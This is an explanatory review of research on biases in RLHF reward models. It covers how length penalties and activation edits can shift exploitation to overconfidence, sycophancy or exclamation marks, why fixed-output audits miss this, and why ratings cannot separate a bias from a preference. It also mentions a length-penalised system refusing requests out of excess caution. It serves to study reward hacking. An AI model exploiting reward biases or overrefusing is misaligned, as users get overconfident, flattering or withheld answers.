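To see whether substitution happens in a language model, Lamparth and colleagues used one of the simplest corrections available, a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, against a public reward model on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They subtracted λ points from each answer's reward for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four times at each value of λ with different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps and used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt (four in this case) and makes the better ones more likely.

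| Average across runs | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the system states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the chance that the system states higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence carries no information about whether an answer is correct. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the system answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed the same. The change in how often the system switched its answer to agree with users was not statistically significant.

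The penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended, but the system also got 27% fewer TriviaQA questions right, while its stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF in general. This is harmful bias substitution by Lamparth and colleagues' definitions.

The cause of the damage is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues think that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models give higher scores to the more confident answers that result. That probably explains part of the change. However, a length penalty could raise confidence even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. In the two-feature calculation, a length slope of −0.5 and a confidence slope of zero still raise average confidence by 0.25, because shorter answers tend to be more confident.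 Accuracy may also have fallen more directly, because a system that writes less before committing to an answer has less room to work it out. This would fit the unchanged MMLU score if choosing from a list requires less working out. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence.

The experiment also gave the uncorrected system little opportunity to exploit a preference for length, because answers were limited to 256 tokens during training. It involved only one policy model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

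A separate measurement suggests that correcting length bias could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that an AI judge classed as endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty should favour endorsement. Yet sycophancy did not reliably rise in the training experiment, which measured it differently. When the researchers asked the same models for a simple verdict on each post, the verdicts were not reliably associated with length. Developers can use such correlations to decide which features to watch, but not to predict reliably what training will do.

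### Overcorrected length and other persistent biases

The reward model in the training experiment may not have needed a length penalty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside four others in *One Bias After Another*. Four of the five are recent and perform well on RewardBench2, a standard test of how often reward models prefer the better answer. The fifth dates from 2023 and builds on DeBERTa, an older language model.

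For each of a set of school maths problems, a language model generated a correct answer, a wrong answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the padded ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without padding. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct answer far more often when it was padded, although it could not distinguish the two at normal lengths. Padding had the opposite effect on several newer models, making them more likely to prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one.

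Fein and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. This looks like overcorrection, though the study compares different reward models rather than the same model before and after curation. A rater might reasonably prefer a 171-word answer to a 477-word one for a school maths problem, but presumably not if the shorter answer is wrong.

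Lamparth and colleagues used the reward model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B, which was among those that penalised padding. Its scores rose with length across the more varied answers in RewardBench2 (rank correlation 0.27), but the longer answers there may have been better. The length penalty may therefore have enlarged an existing error. If so, the training experiment shows the effects of both substitution and a new or larger error, and its results cannot separate the two.

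Fein and colleagues' results on hedging support the idea that the policy could earn more reward by sounding confident. They compared direct answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure". All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the researchers hedged only the correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at scoring them above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. Skywork-Llama-8B thus already favoured confident answers before anyone penalised length.

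To correct these biases, Fein and colleagues edited the reward models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents verbosity. They then subtracted the part of each activation that lies along this direction before the network calculated its score. They used the same method to find directions for hedging and for an answer's position in a list, which also influenced all five reward models.

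This worked fairly well for length, hedging and position. Removing the length direction closed much of the gap between concise and padded answers, both in models that favoured padding and in models that penalised it. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing all three directions together gave the same 69.3%. Fein and colleagues concluded that their method does no significant harm, but they counted any loss below five percentage points as acceptable, and five points is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

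The right amount of removal varied between reward models. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers. They measured how strongly the label a reward model preferred for a correct answer correlated with whether the model could identify that answer as correct. A higher correlation means that the reward model favours confidence when it is justified.

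| Reward model | No removal | Half removed | Fully removed | One and a half times removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Fully removing the preference for confident labels doubled the correlation for the first model and eliminated most of it for the other two. Fein and colleagues suggest that this preference was mostly spurious in the first model but partly justified in the others. A correction of the same strength can therefore remove an error from one reward model and useful information from another.

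Sycophancy was hard to correct this way. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The reward models agreed with the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time when it was wrong, and between 60% and almost 100% of the time when it was right. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

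In the flattery example, subtracting b̂·f works when flattery adds nothing to an answer's value, whatever else is true of the answer. But the value of agreeing with a user depends on whether the user is right, so no single slope on agreement can be correct in every case. A rater model would need to separate the rater's wish to hear agreement from the rater's beliefs about the facts, and developers would then need to know the facts. Papadatos and Freedman's earlier success in reducing sycophancy with a similar linear method does not conflict with this result, because they tested it on feedback about poems, where the user's opinion could not be factually right or wrong.

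Fein and colleagues also found that reward scores depend on how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with others, and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value for some language models. They regard this bias, like sycophancy, as too entangled with content for a simple linear correction. This bias would be a strange mistake for a human rater, and it may come partly from the models that wrote the training answers.

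Most of these results are scores on prepared answers. For length alone, Fein and colleagues also tested optimisation by having each corrected reward model choose the best of 64 answers. Average accuracy on maths problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, length-adjusted win rates rose for four of the five reward models. These gains are modest, and the test did not measure the confidence or sycophancy of the chosen answers, where substitution might have appeared.

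### Correcting several style biases at once

If substitution depends on other biases that remain in the reward, developers could try to correct them together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) does this for five features of style: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the wording of the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The method identifies neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with each feature, and fixes that activity at its median value whenever the model scores an answer. It requires no retraining and changes less than 2% of the neurons.

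They also trained language models with the corrected scores. For each of 60,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst of five answers. The researchers then trained on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning stage. For comparison, they applied two corrections for length alone. One subtracts a fixed amount per character, and the other estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. The results below are for Gemma-2-9b-it, a model from Google, with a reward model called GRM.

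| Correction to the reward model | Mean length in characters after training | Exclamation marks per answer after training | Share of preferred answers in the training pairs with more exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,538 | 0.50 | 67.6% |
| Fixed length penalty | 1,194 | 0.66 | 59.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | 1,446 | 0.62 | 66.3% |
| All five style features | 1,511 | 0.49 | 61.9% |

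Before this training, the model's answers averaged 1,323 characters and 0.42 exclamation marks. Both length corrections shortened answers, and the fixed penalty made them shorter than they were before training. Both also led to more exclamation marks than training on the uncorrected reward did. This looks like substitution, with exploitation moving from length to exclamation marks, a harmless feature in which the shift is easy to see.

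The last column shows that both length corrections made the reward model less likely to prefer the answer with more exclamation marks, yet the trained policy used more of them. Anyone who inspected only the training pairs would have expected it to use fewer. This is a small example of why Lamparth and colleagues want researchers to test the trained policy as well. They prove that scores on a fixed set of outputs cannot distinguish a bias that was removed from one that moved.

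One feature in one experiment is limited evidence, however. The averages have no error bars, and exclamation marks are rare enough that a few enthusiastic answers could shift them. With a second reward model, FsfairX, neither length correction increased exclamation marks. In both experiments the length corrections also reduced paragraphs and bold text, presumably because longer answers have more of both. This is the favourable case in the two-feature calculation, where the features are positively correlated and correcting one bias also reduces the other.

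Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of any such increase in exclamation marks as an advantage of their method. It may be, but their method also reduced length much less than the others did. It shortened Gemma's answers by 27 characters with GRM and by 2 with FsfairX, so there was little selection pressure to shift from length to exclamation marks. A fairer comparison would adjust all the methods to reduce length by the same amount.

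It is also hard to say whether true reward rose. With GRM, the fixed length penalty raised Gemma's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 58.8% to 61.5% but lowered its unadjusted win rate from 57.2% to 50.0%. The five-feature correction also raised the adjusted rate and lowered the unadjusted one, each by less than one point. An AI judge decided these comparisons, and Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may share the biases under study. The fixed penalty was either a contaminated success or a harmful substitution, depending on which win rate we trust.

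### Corrections as practised and correct inversions

None of these corrections inverts a model of the rater, which is the main objection to using the results against bias-aware reward models. Lamparth and colleagues point out that their length penalty has a fixed coefficient instead of an estimated one. They did not derive the values 4 and 8 from evidence about how much raters overrate long answers. Fein and colleagues, and Shinoda and colleagues, remove whatever in the network tracks a feature, including any part that reflects what raters want.

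All the experiments also start from reward models that were already trained, so some of these biases may be the reward models' own errors, which a model of the raters can't correct. The penalty on long answers in newer reward models seems especially unlikely to be the raters' error if it comes from developers' attempts to remove a bias toward them.

These points weaken the length-penalty experiment as evidence about inversion, but they do not weaken the two-feature calculation. In that calculation, developers remove exactly the undeserved reward for length, as a correct inversion of the length bias would, and confidence still rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The result would be the same if both biases belonged to the raters. So a rater model can be right about the bias it covers and still make the system more overconfident, if it omits a second bias whose effect the first was limiting. If a rater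 model covered every bias exactly, neither feature would earn undeserved reward, so exploitation could not move from one to the other.

Real rater models will fall between these cases, and nobody seems to have tested one for substitution. Researchers could start by simulating raters with known biases towards length and confidence, then train one policy on a reward model that inverts only the length bias and another on a reward model that inverts both. Because they would know the true reward, they could measure how much of any change in confidence comes from the omitted bias and how much from errors in estimating the included one. Training a third policy with the fixed length penalty could show how much of the damage in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment a proper estimate would have avoided.

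## Whether tests can tell a removed incentive from a moved one

Developers can test a corrected reward model without training anything, by scoring a fixed set of outputs, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. Some corrections are guaranteed to pass such a test. Suppose developers measure how steeply scores rise with length across 10,000 stored answers, subtract that slope times each answer's length, and measure again on the same answers. The new slope is exactly zero. Linear regression guarantees this even if raters valued length or the correction later ruins the trained system. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the slopes on all other measured features stay the same, so the correction appears to have affected only length.

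The policy then produces outputs that differ from the stored answers. Suppose the undeserved reward for flattery is 0.5f + 0.1f², where f is the amount of flattery and is normally distributed in the stored answers with mean 0 and variance 1. The best-fitting slope is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.1f², whose best-fitting slope across the stored answers is zero. But at about 3 units of flattery, each further unit still earns about 0.6, which is more than the developers removed. Testing on new answers from the same source would not reveal this, because they would contain just as little flattery.

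Something similar happens with DPO, which has no separate reward model but implies a reward through how much it raises each answer's probability. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which this implied reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on answers the trained policy wrote. With a length penalty added, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in implied reward on the policy's answers in 11 of 12 settings.

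### Four outcomes with identical scores

A more sophisticated test on the same fixed outputs would not solve the problem. In Theorem 3.9, Lamparth and colleagues describe four situations that no test on the audit distribution can distinguish, not even a test that uses each output's true reward. Yet the correction leads to a successful mitigation, a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection, depending on the situation.

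In the construction, each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality. True reward is quality alone, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes the length term exactly. In the audit distribution, the three features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The four situations differ only in the starting policy, in whose outputs length may be correlated with confidence or quality. The table shows the effect of the correction at τ = 1, compared with training on the original reward. The theorem allows a range of correlations, including 0.25.

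| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the starting policy's long answers tend to be worse, so quality improves once training stops favouring length. In the last row, long answers tend to be better, so the same correction lowers quality. The audit distribution does not show these correlations because its outputs do not come from the starting policy.

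Confidence falls in the two middle rows, which counts as redirection only because the taxonomy includes decreases. But changing that correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 instead, and the proof still holds.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but not that they are common, and tests on fixed outputs still provide some information. Wen and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error and optimised a policy against each. A reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted how well its policy did when scored by the other reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under PPO. However, those reward models differed in how noisy their training data were, and accuracy may be a worse guide when two reward models are equally accurate but have different biases.

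Developers can also partly get around the theorem by drawing the audit outputs from the starting policy. If they know τ, they can weight each output by exp(r/τ) to estimate, without any training, what the trained policy would produce. This works only if the sample contains the kinds of output the trained policy would favour. In an earlier example, the starting policy gave a strange answer one time in a million, and training raised its share to 99.8%. A sample of 10,000 answers from the starting policy has a 99% chance of not including that answer.

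### Testing what the trained policy does

The companion result, Theorem 3.10, covers tests that compare a policy trained with the correction to one trained without it. Developers can always tell the four outcomes apart if they know the average true reward and the average amount of every untargeted spurious feature under each policy. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these quantities. The theorem is useful mainly because it specifies what developers should measure.

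Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a change only if it exceeds the statistical noise. Developers who track ten independent features at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather raise false alarms than miss a substitution. But under their rule, noisier data also make developers more likely to conclude that no other feature moved. If their experiment can't detect a large rise in confidence, they may miss one and report that the incentive was removed. Developers could avoid this by deciding beforehand how large a change would matter and collecting enough data to rule it out.

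### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections on five reward models. One was the activation edit from Fein and colleagues. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it from the scores. For each prompt, a small language model generated 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The test prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers fitted the corrections on separate prompts.

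Judged by the correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval answers together, the method of Huang and colleagues succeeded. The average size of this pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model choosing among answers to one prompt is affected only by the correlation within that prompt:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval, before → after | Within-prompt correlation on GSM8K, before → after | AlpacaEval win rate against the uncorrected choice |
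|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% |

After the correction, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher on AlpacaEval, while all five tended to score longer ones higher on GSM8K. On both benchmarks, the within-prompt correlation between length and score was stronger on average than before.

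A pooled correlation mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts. Suppose one prompt gets answers of about 100 words that score about 1, and another gets answers of about 300 words that score about 3. Within each prompt, length has no effect on the score. A pooled fit still gives a slope of one point per 100 words, and the correction subtracts that amount. This removes the pooled correlation, but an answer 50 words longer than another to the same prompt now scores half a point lower. On maths problems, the correlation between prompts may be negative, because harder problems need longer solutions and may get lower scores. That could explain why the correction had opposite effects on the two benchmarks.

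Detecting this mistake didn't require a trained policy, because within-prompt correlations can also be computed from fixed outputs. Score differences between prompts affect neither raters' picks nor training, so a length correction should ignore them. Lamparth and colleagues describe a correction that does this by first subtracting each prompt's average.

However, the within-prompt correlations poorly predicted which corrections helped. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest preference for short answers on AlpacaEval, yet its win rate rose slightly. The activation edit brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation almost to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, but the answers it then chose won only 46.2% of comparisons, the worst result in the re-test. These results are the better evidence for testing which answers a reward model selects as well as how it scores them.

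The re-test is also limited because most win rates were within two points of 50%, and the length-controlled win rate can shift when answer length changes. The researchers used Huang and colleagues' method at only one strength, which they didn't tune. They also didn't measure confidence or other untargeted features of the chosen answers, so where true reward seemed to fall, they couldn't tell substitution from overcorrection.

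### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases in reward models or in preference training. None reports enough to certify a successful mitigation:

- Five show true reward falling in at least one setting. For Huang and colleagues and for Fein and colleagues, this evidence comes from the re-test.
- Twelve report that true reward rose under the trained or selected outputs, but do not track the untargeted features needed to rule out substitution.
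- The remaining thirteen do not measure the effect on true reward under those outputs at all.

No surveyed work measured how confident the trained system sounded, the feature that shifted in the length-penalty experiment.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) shows what developers usually count as success. It fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, much as Huang and colleagues do, and reports higher length-controlled win rates and less verbose answers after DPO and best-of-N sampling. These results are based on what the system produces, so they are better evidence than a correlation on stored answers. But a system that had also become overconfident could get the same results.

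The survey therefore shows that the evidence is incomplete, not that most corrections fail. Earlier researchers also had no particular reason to meet the standard the survey applies to their papers.

### The recommended protocol

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers who claim to have corrected a bias should:

- train or select outputs with the original and the corrected reward, using at least two starting policies from different model families;
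- measure true reward on the resulting outputs, along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy;
- report how widely scores vary before and after the correction, because tests based on rankings cannot detect a change of scale;
- estimate the correction from different sources, such as human raters and AI judges, and check whether the outcome changes;
- try partial corrections if true reward does not rise.

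Meeting the full standard takes a lot of compute. Two starting policies, two rewards and four random seeds require 16 training runs, and estimating the correction from a second source raises the total to 24. Best-of-N sampling takes less compute but imitates training less closely. Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment doesn't meet the full standard either, because it uses only one starting policy.

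Some existing benchmarks already do part of this. Lamparth and colleagues say that RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs where the worse answer has the more favourable length or formatting, and that its scores were checked against policies trained on four reward models. But a one-time check of the benchmark can't show what a particular correction will do. Lamparth and colleagues argue that benchmark developers and researchers who propose corrections need to adopt the protocol together, since each group controls some of the necessary measurements.

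Partial corrections help developers tell the two causes of overcorrection apart. If no partial correction raises true reward, Lamparth and colleagues conclude that length carried information about something valuable, but this doesn't always follow. In the earlier example where length was worthless but correlated with quality, every partial correction lowers quality at a fixed τ. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their linear example of overcorrection behaves the same way. Comparing policies that have moved equally far from the starting policy would avoid this mistake.

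### Features nobody measured, and averages that hide changes

Even the full protocol can only show that exploitation did not move to the features the developers measured. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Miao and colleagues in which a length-penalised system still got worse late in training, apparently because it had begun refusing requests out of excessive caution. Developers who measured only length, confidence and sycophancy might have missed this. The study did not compare these refusals with those of an unpenalised system, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused them.

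Automated searches can suggest further features to track, including some that few developers would think of. Wang and colleagues ran one on the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that an AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation attributed to a named official. But the search shows only what the reward model favours, and a policy may never learn to exploit those features.

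The protocol also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. In the earlier example of strained raters, flattery rose on distressing subjects, but the average did not show it. Reporting results separately for different kinds of prompt would reveal such changes, provided developers knew which kinds to separate.

### When true reward is the thing in dispute

In the length-penalty experiment, accuracy on factual questions served as true reward, and few people would object to that. A rater's bias towards flattery is harder to test, because people can disagree about what the flattery is worth. Take the flattery example again, with b = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and flattery independent of quality. Training on the naive reward raises average flattery to 5, while an exact correction keeps it at 0. Average quality is the same either way. The verdict on the correction then depends entirely on the assumed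 value of flattery:

| What counts as true reward | Value of one unit of flattery | Effect of the correction on true reward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raters' judgement in the moment | 0.5 | −2.5 | Overcorrection |
| A standard on which flattery is worthless | 0 | 0 | Silent non-op |
| A standard on which flattery does mild harm | −0.1 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |

The middle verdict is odd because the correction removed all the exploitation. Under Lamparth and colleagues' taxonomy, a correction succeeds only if true reward rises. In this example, flattery displaced nothing of value, so removing it did not raise true reward.

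New ratings from the same people, collected in the same way, would always produce the result in the first row. A test of a bias-aware reward model therefore needs a measure of value that the suspected bias doesn't affect. Tasks with checkable answers provide such a measure for bias towards agreement on factual questions, but not for bias involving tone or emotional support. Developers could ask raters to judge again with more time or information, but would have to justify treating the later judgement as correct. An AI judge may share the raters' bias or have a different one.

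Expert judgement may not settle the matter either. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same AI responses about mental health. Their agreement was low, with an intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement. Interviews with the psychiatrists suggested that consistent differences between them came from incompatible clinical frameworks, not carelessness. Averaging their ratings would give a single number for true reward but hide their disagreement about what good care is.

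Developers can run parts of the test without an agreed true reward. They can report how much flattery, length and confidence changed, and calculate the verdict under several standards of value. They can also test the rater model's predictions on the trained policy's outputs. For example, if two answers have the same inferred quality but one has two extra units of flattery, a rater model with b̂ = 0.5 and β = 1 predicts that raters will pick the more flattering answer 73% of the time. If they pick it 90% of the time, either the rater model or the inferred quality is wrong for these outputs. If they pick it 73% of the time, the prediction is correct, but the result would be the same if raters valued the flattery rather than being biased by it.

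## Why ratings alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Suppose a rater tends to pick the longer of two answers. The rater may like detail and value the extra length, or may get nothing from it and pick long answers because length looks like effort. The ratings are the same in both cases, so developers cannot tell from them alone whether to keep the reward for length because the rater values it or remove it because length only sways the rater.

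Let ℓ be an answer's length in pages, v what a page is really worth to the rater, and b how much the rater overrates a page. The rater judges an answer by q + v·ℓ + b·ℓ, so the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(rater picks y₁ over y₂) = σ( β · [ (q₁ − q₂) + (v + b)·(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) ] )

Only the sum v + b appears. Suppose this sum is 0.5, β = 1, and two equally good answers differ by two pages:

| What a page is worth (v) | Bias per page (b) | Chance of picking the longer answer | What the two extra pages are worth to the rater |
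|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 73% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 73% | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 73% | −0.5 |

Each possible rating has the same probability in all four rows. Developers who start 70% confident that the rater is biased will therefore still be 70% confident after a million ratings, even if they know β and the quality of every answer. This ambiguity is about which rater model is right, unlike the ambiguity about outcomes that raters cannot see.

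### Any behaviour fits any values

The length example is a special case of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p, which includes all the person's biases, turns those wants into actions. Together they produce the person's policy, p(R) = π.

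Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and simply outputs π. They describe three explanations that fit any behaviour at all. Applied to the rater who picks long answers, they look like this, next to the explanation that developers correcting for length have in mind:

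| Explanation | What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | What a system serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner | Exactly the answers they pick | Takes the best option | Copy the rater's picks, long answers included |
| Anti-rational planner | The opposite of what they pick | Takes the worst option | Produce the answers the rater rejects |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
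| Intended explanation | Good answers | Aims for quality, but overrates length | Produce good answers of any length |

The anti-rational planner corresponds to a negative β in the Boltzmann formula. Reversing the signs of both β and r leaves their product unchanged, so a rater who reliably picks what they like gives the same ratings as a rater with the opposite preferences who reliably picks what they hate.

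### Why the simplest explanation isn't the intended one

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out implausible ones, such as that raters hate everything they choose. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can together generate the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy produces each of the three strange explanations, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, "the person wants whatever they do" requires no knowledge of psychology. The intended explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Two minus signs turn one into the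 other, so simplicity cannot separate a reward function from its reverse.

The intended explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify how much each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine, so a full explanation would have to include how much of each price was due to the bias. It would also have to define what counts as rational, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions.

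Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it, though the argument about mirror images doesn't rely on it. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is a single character. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code, and this assumption seems fair.

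In practice, developers narrow the set of possible planners by using the Boltzmann formula with a positive β, which excludes the anti-rational and indifferent raters from the start. But they assume a positive β rather than infer it from the ratings, and the assumption doesn't distinguish a rater who values long answers from one who is impressed by length. Both are ordinary people, and neither is obviously simpler to describe.

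### How much a system could lose

Regret is the difference between the value a policy achieves and the most any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that for any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

Suppose a system must give either a long or a short answer. The right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, and the system has no information about which is right. If it always gives the long answer, its regret could be 2, the largest possible. If it flips a coin, its regret is 1 on average whichever answer is right, and no other policy can guarantee a lower average.

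This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including many that nobody would attribute to a person. Developers who make sensible assumptions should do far better, but the improvement will come from those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible for a person and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that describing how things are cannot establish how they ought to be.

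### Learning biases across tasks

Shah and colleagues designed their 2019 experiments with this impossibility result in mind. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. A person who always does the worst thing also fits that assumption, so they also had to assume either that the rewards in some tasks were known or that the person was nearly rational.

They simulated twelve people moving around small grids, half of whom also made random errors. The neural network learned from 8,000 demonstrations by each person, and the researchers measured how much of the possible true reward a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred one:

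| Assumption used to infer the reward | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| The planner is unknown, but rewards are known in some tasks | 90% |
| The planner is unknown, but close to rational | 85–86% |
| The planner is unknown, with neither extra assumption | Between −4% and 3% |

Learning the planner therefore helped, but only with an extra assumption. Using a network also reduced the reward recovered. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners recovered 86–89%. The exact planner also did well for most of the biased people who made no random errors, even though it wrongly assumed they were close to rational. However, it recovered only 9% for an otherwise rational person who made random errors.

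In the last row of the table, a version of the network trained without either extra assumption predicted 72% of a rational person's moves on new grids, while no other method exceeded 64%. Yet the reward inferred with this network earned less than 3% of what was possible. So the model that best predicts what people do can still be among the worst at identifying what they want.

Neither extra assumption is easy to apply to the rater who picks long answers. If developers assume the rater is close to rational, the best explanation is that the rater values length, since this fits every rating and involves no error. Developers would then treat a steady bias as a preference and see nothing to correct.

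Knowing the reward in some tasks is more useful. Suppose developers decide that extra length is worthless in answers to simple factual questions, but find that raters still add 0.5 per page. They can then set b = 0.5. If raters add 0.8 per page when judging essays, developers can infer that a page of an essay is really worth 0.3. This works if raters overrate length equally in both tasks, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Developers also have to decide, without relying on the ratings, that length is worthless in factual answers.

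### Predicting people perfectly

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought this problem was far from solved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

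Machine learning normally favours the model that makes the most accurate predictions. But a system with a perfect model of a person can only imitate that person, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, it needs an error model that specifies which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". He doubts that describing human imperfections would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full. He also doesn't expect a principled answer from asking what the brain optimises, because the answer would probably be something like reproductive success.

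Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another as opposed to designing a city. In these domains, people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Some rating work is similarly narrow. When raters check arithmetic, for instance, everyone agrees on what a mistake is. The exception is less helpful for advice or emotional support, where it is often unclear what a rater who made no mistakes would prefer.

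### When a known bias reveals more

Biases can also make it easier to infer what a person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and gave the learner the correct model of each bias. At the right strength, most of the biases revealed more about a person's reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

In one example, a driver has to merge into traffic, and an observer tries to work out which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them and merges otherwise, which gives the observer about one bit of information, as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

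This only works if the bias interacts with what the person wants. The short-sighted driver's mistakes are informative because they depend on how much the driver cares about speed. A rater who adds 0.5 per page regardless of what they value gives no such clue.

Chan and colleagues also found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and relying on prior beliefs. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was enough to do much better. This is a good reason to model biases, but developers can't use the results to identify which tendencies are biases, because the researchers chose each simulated person's reward and bias.

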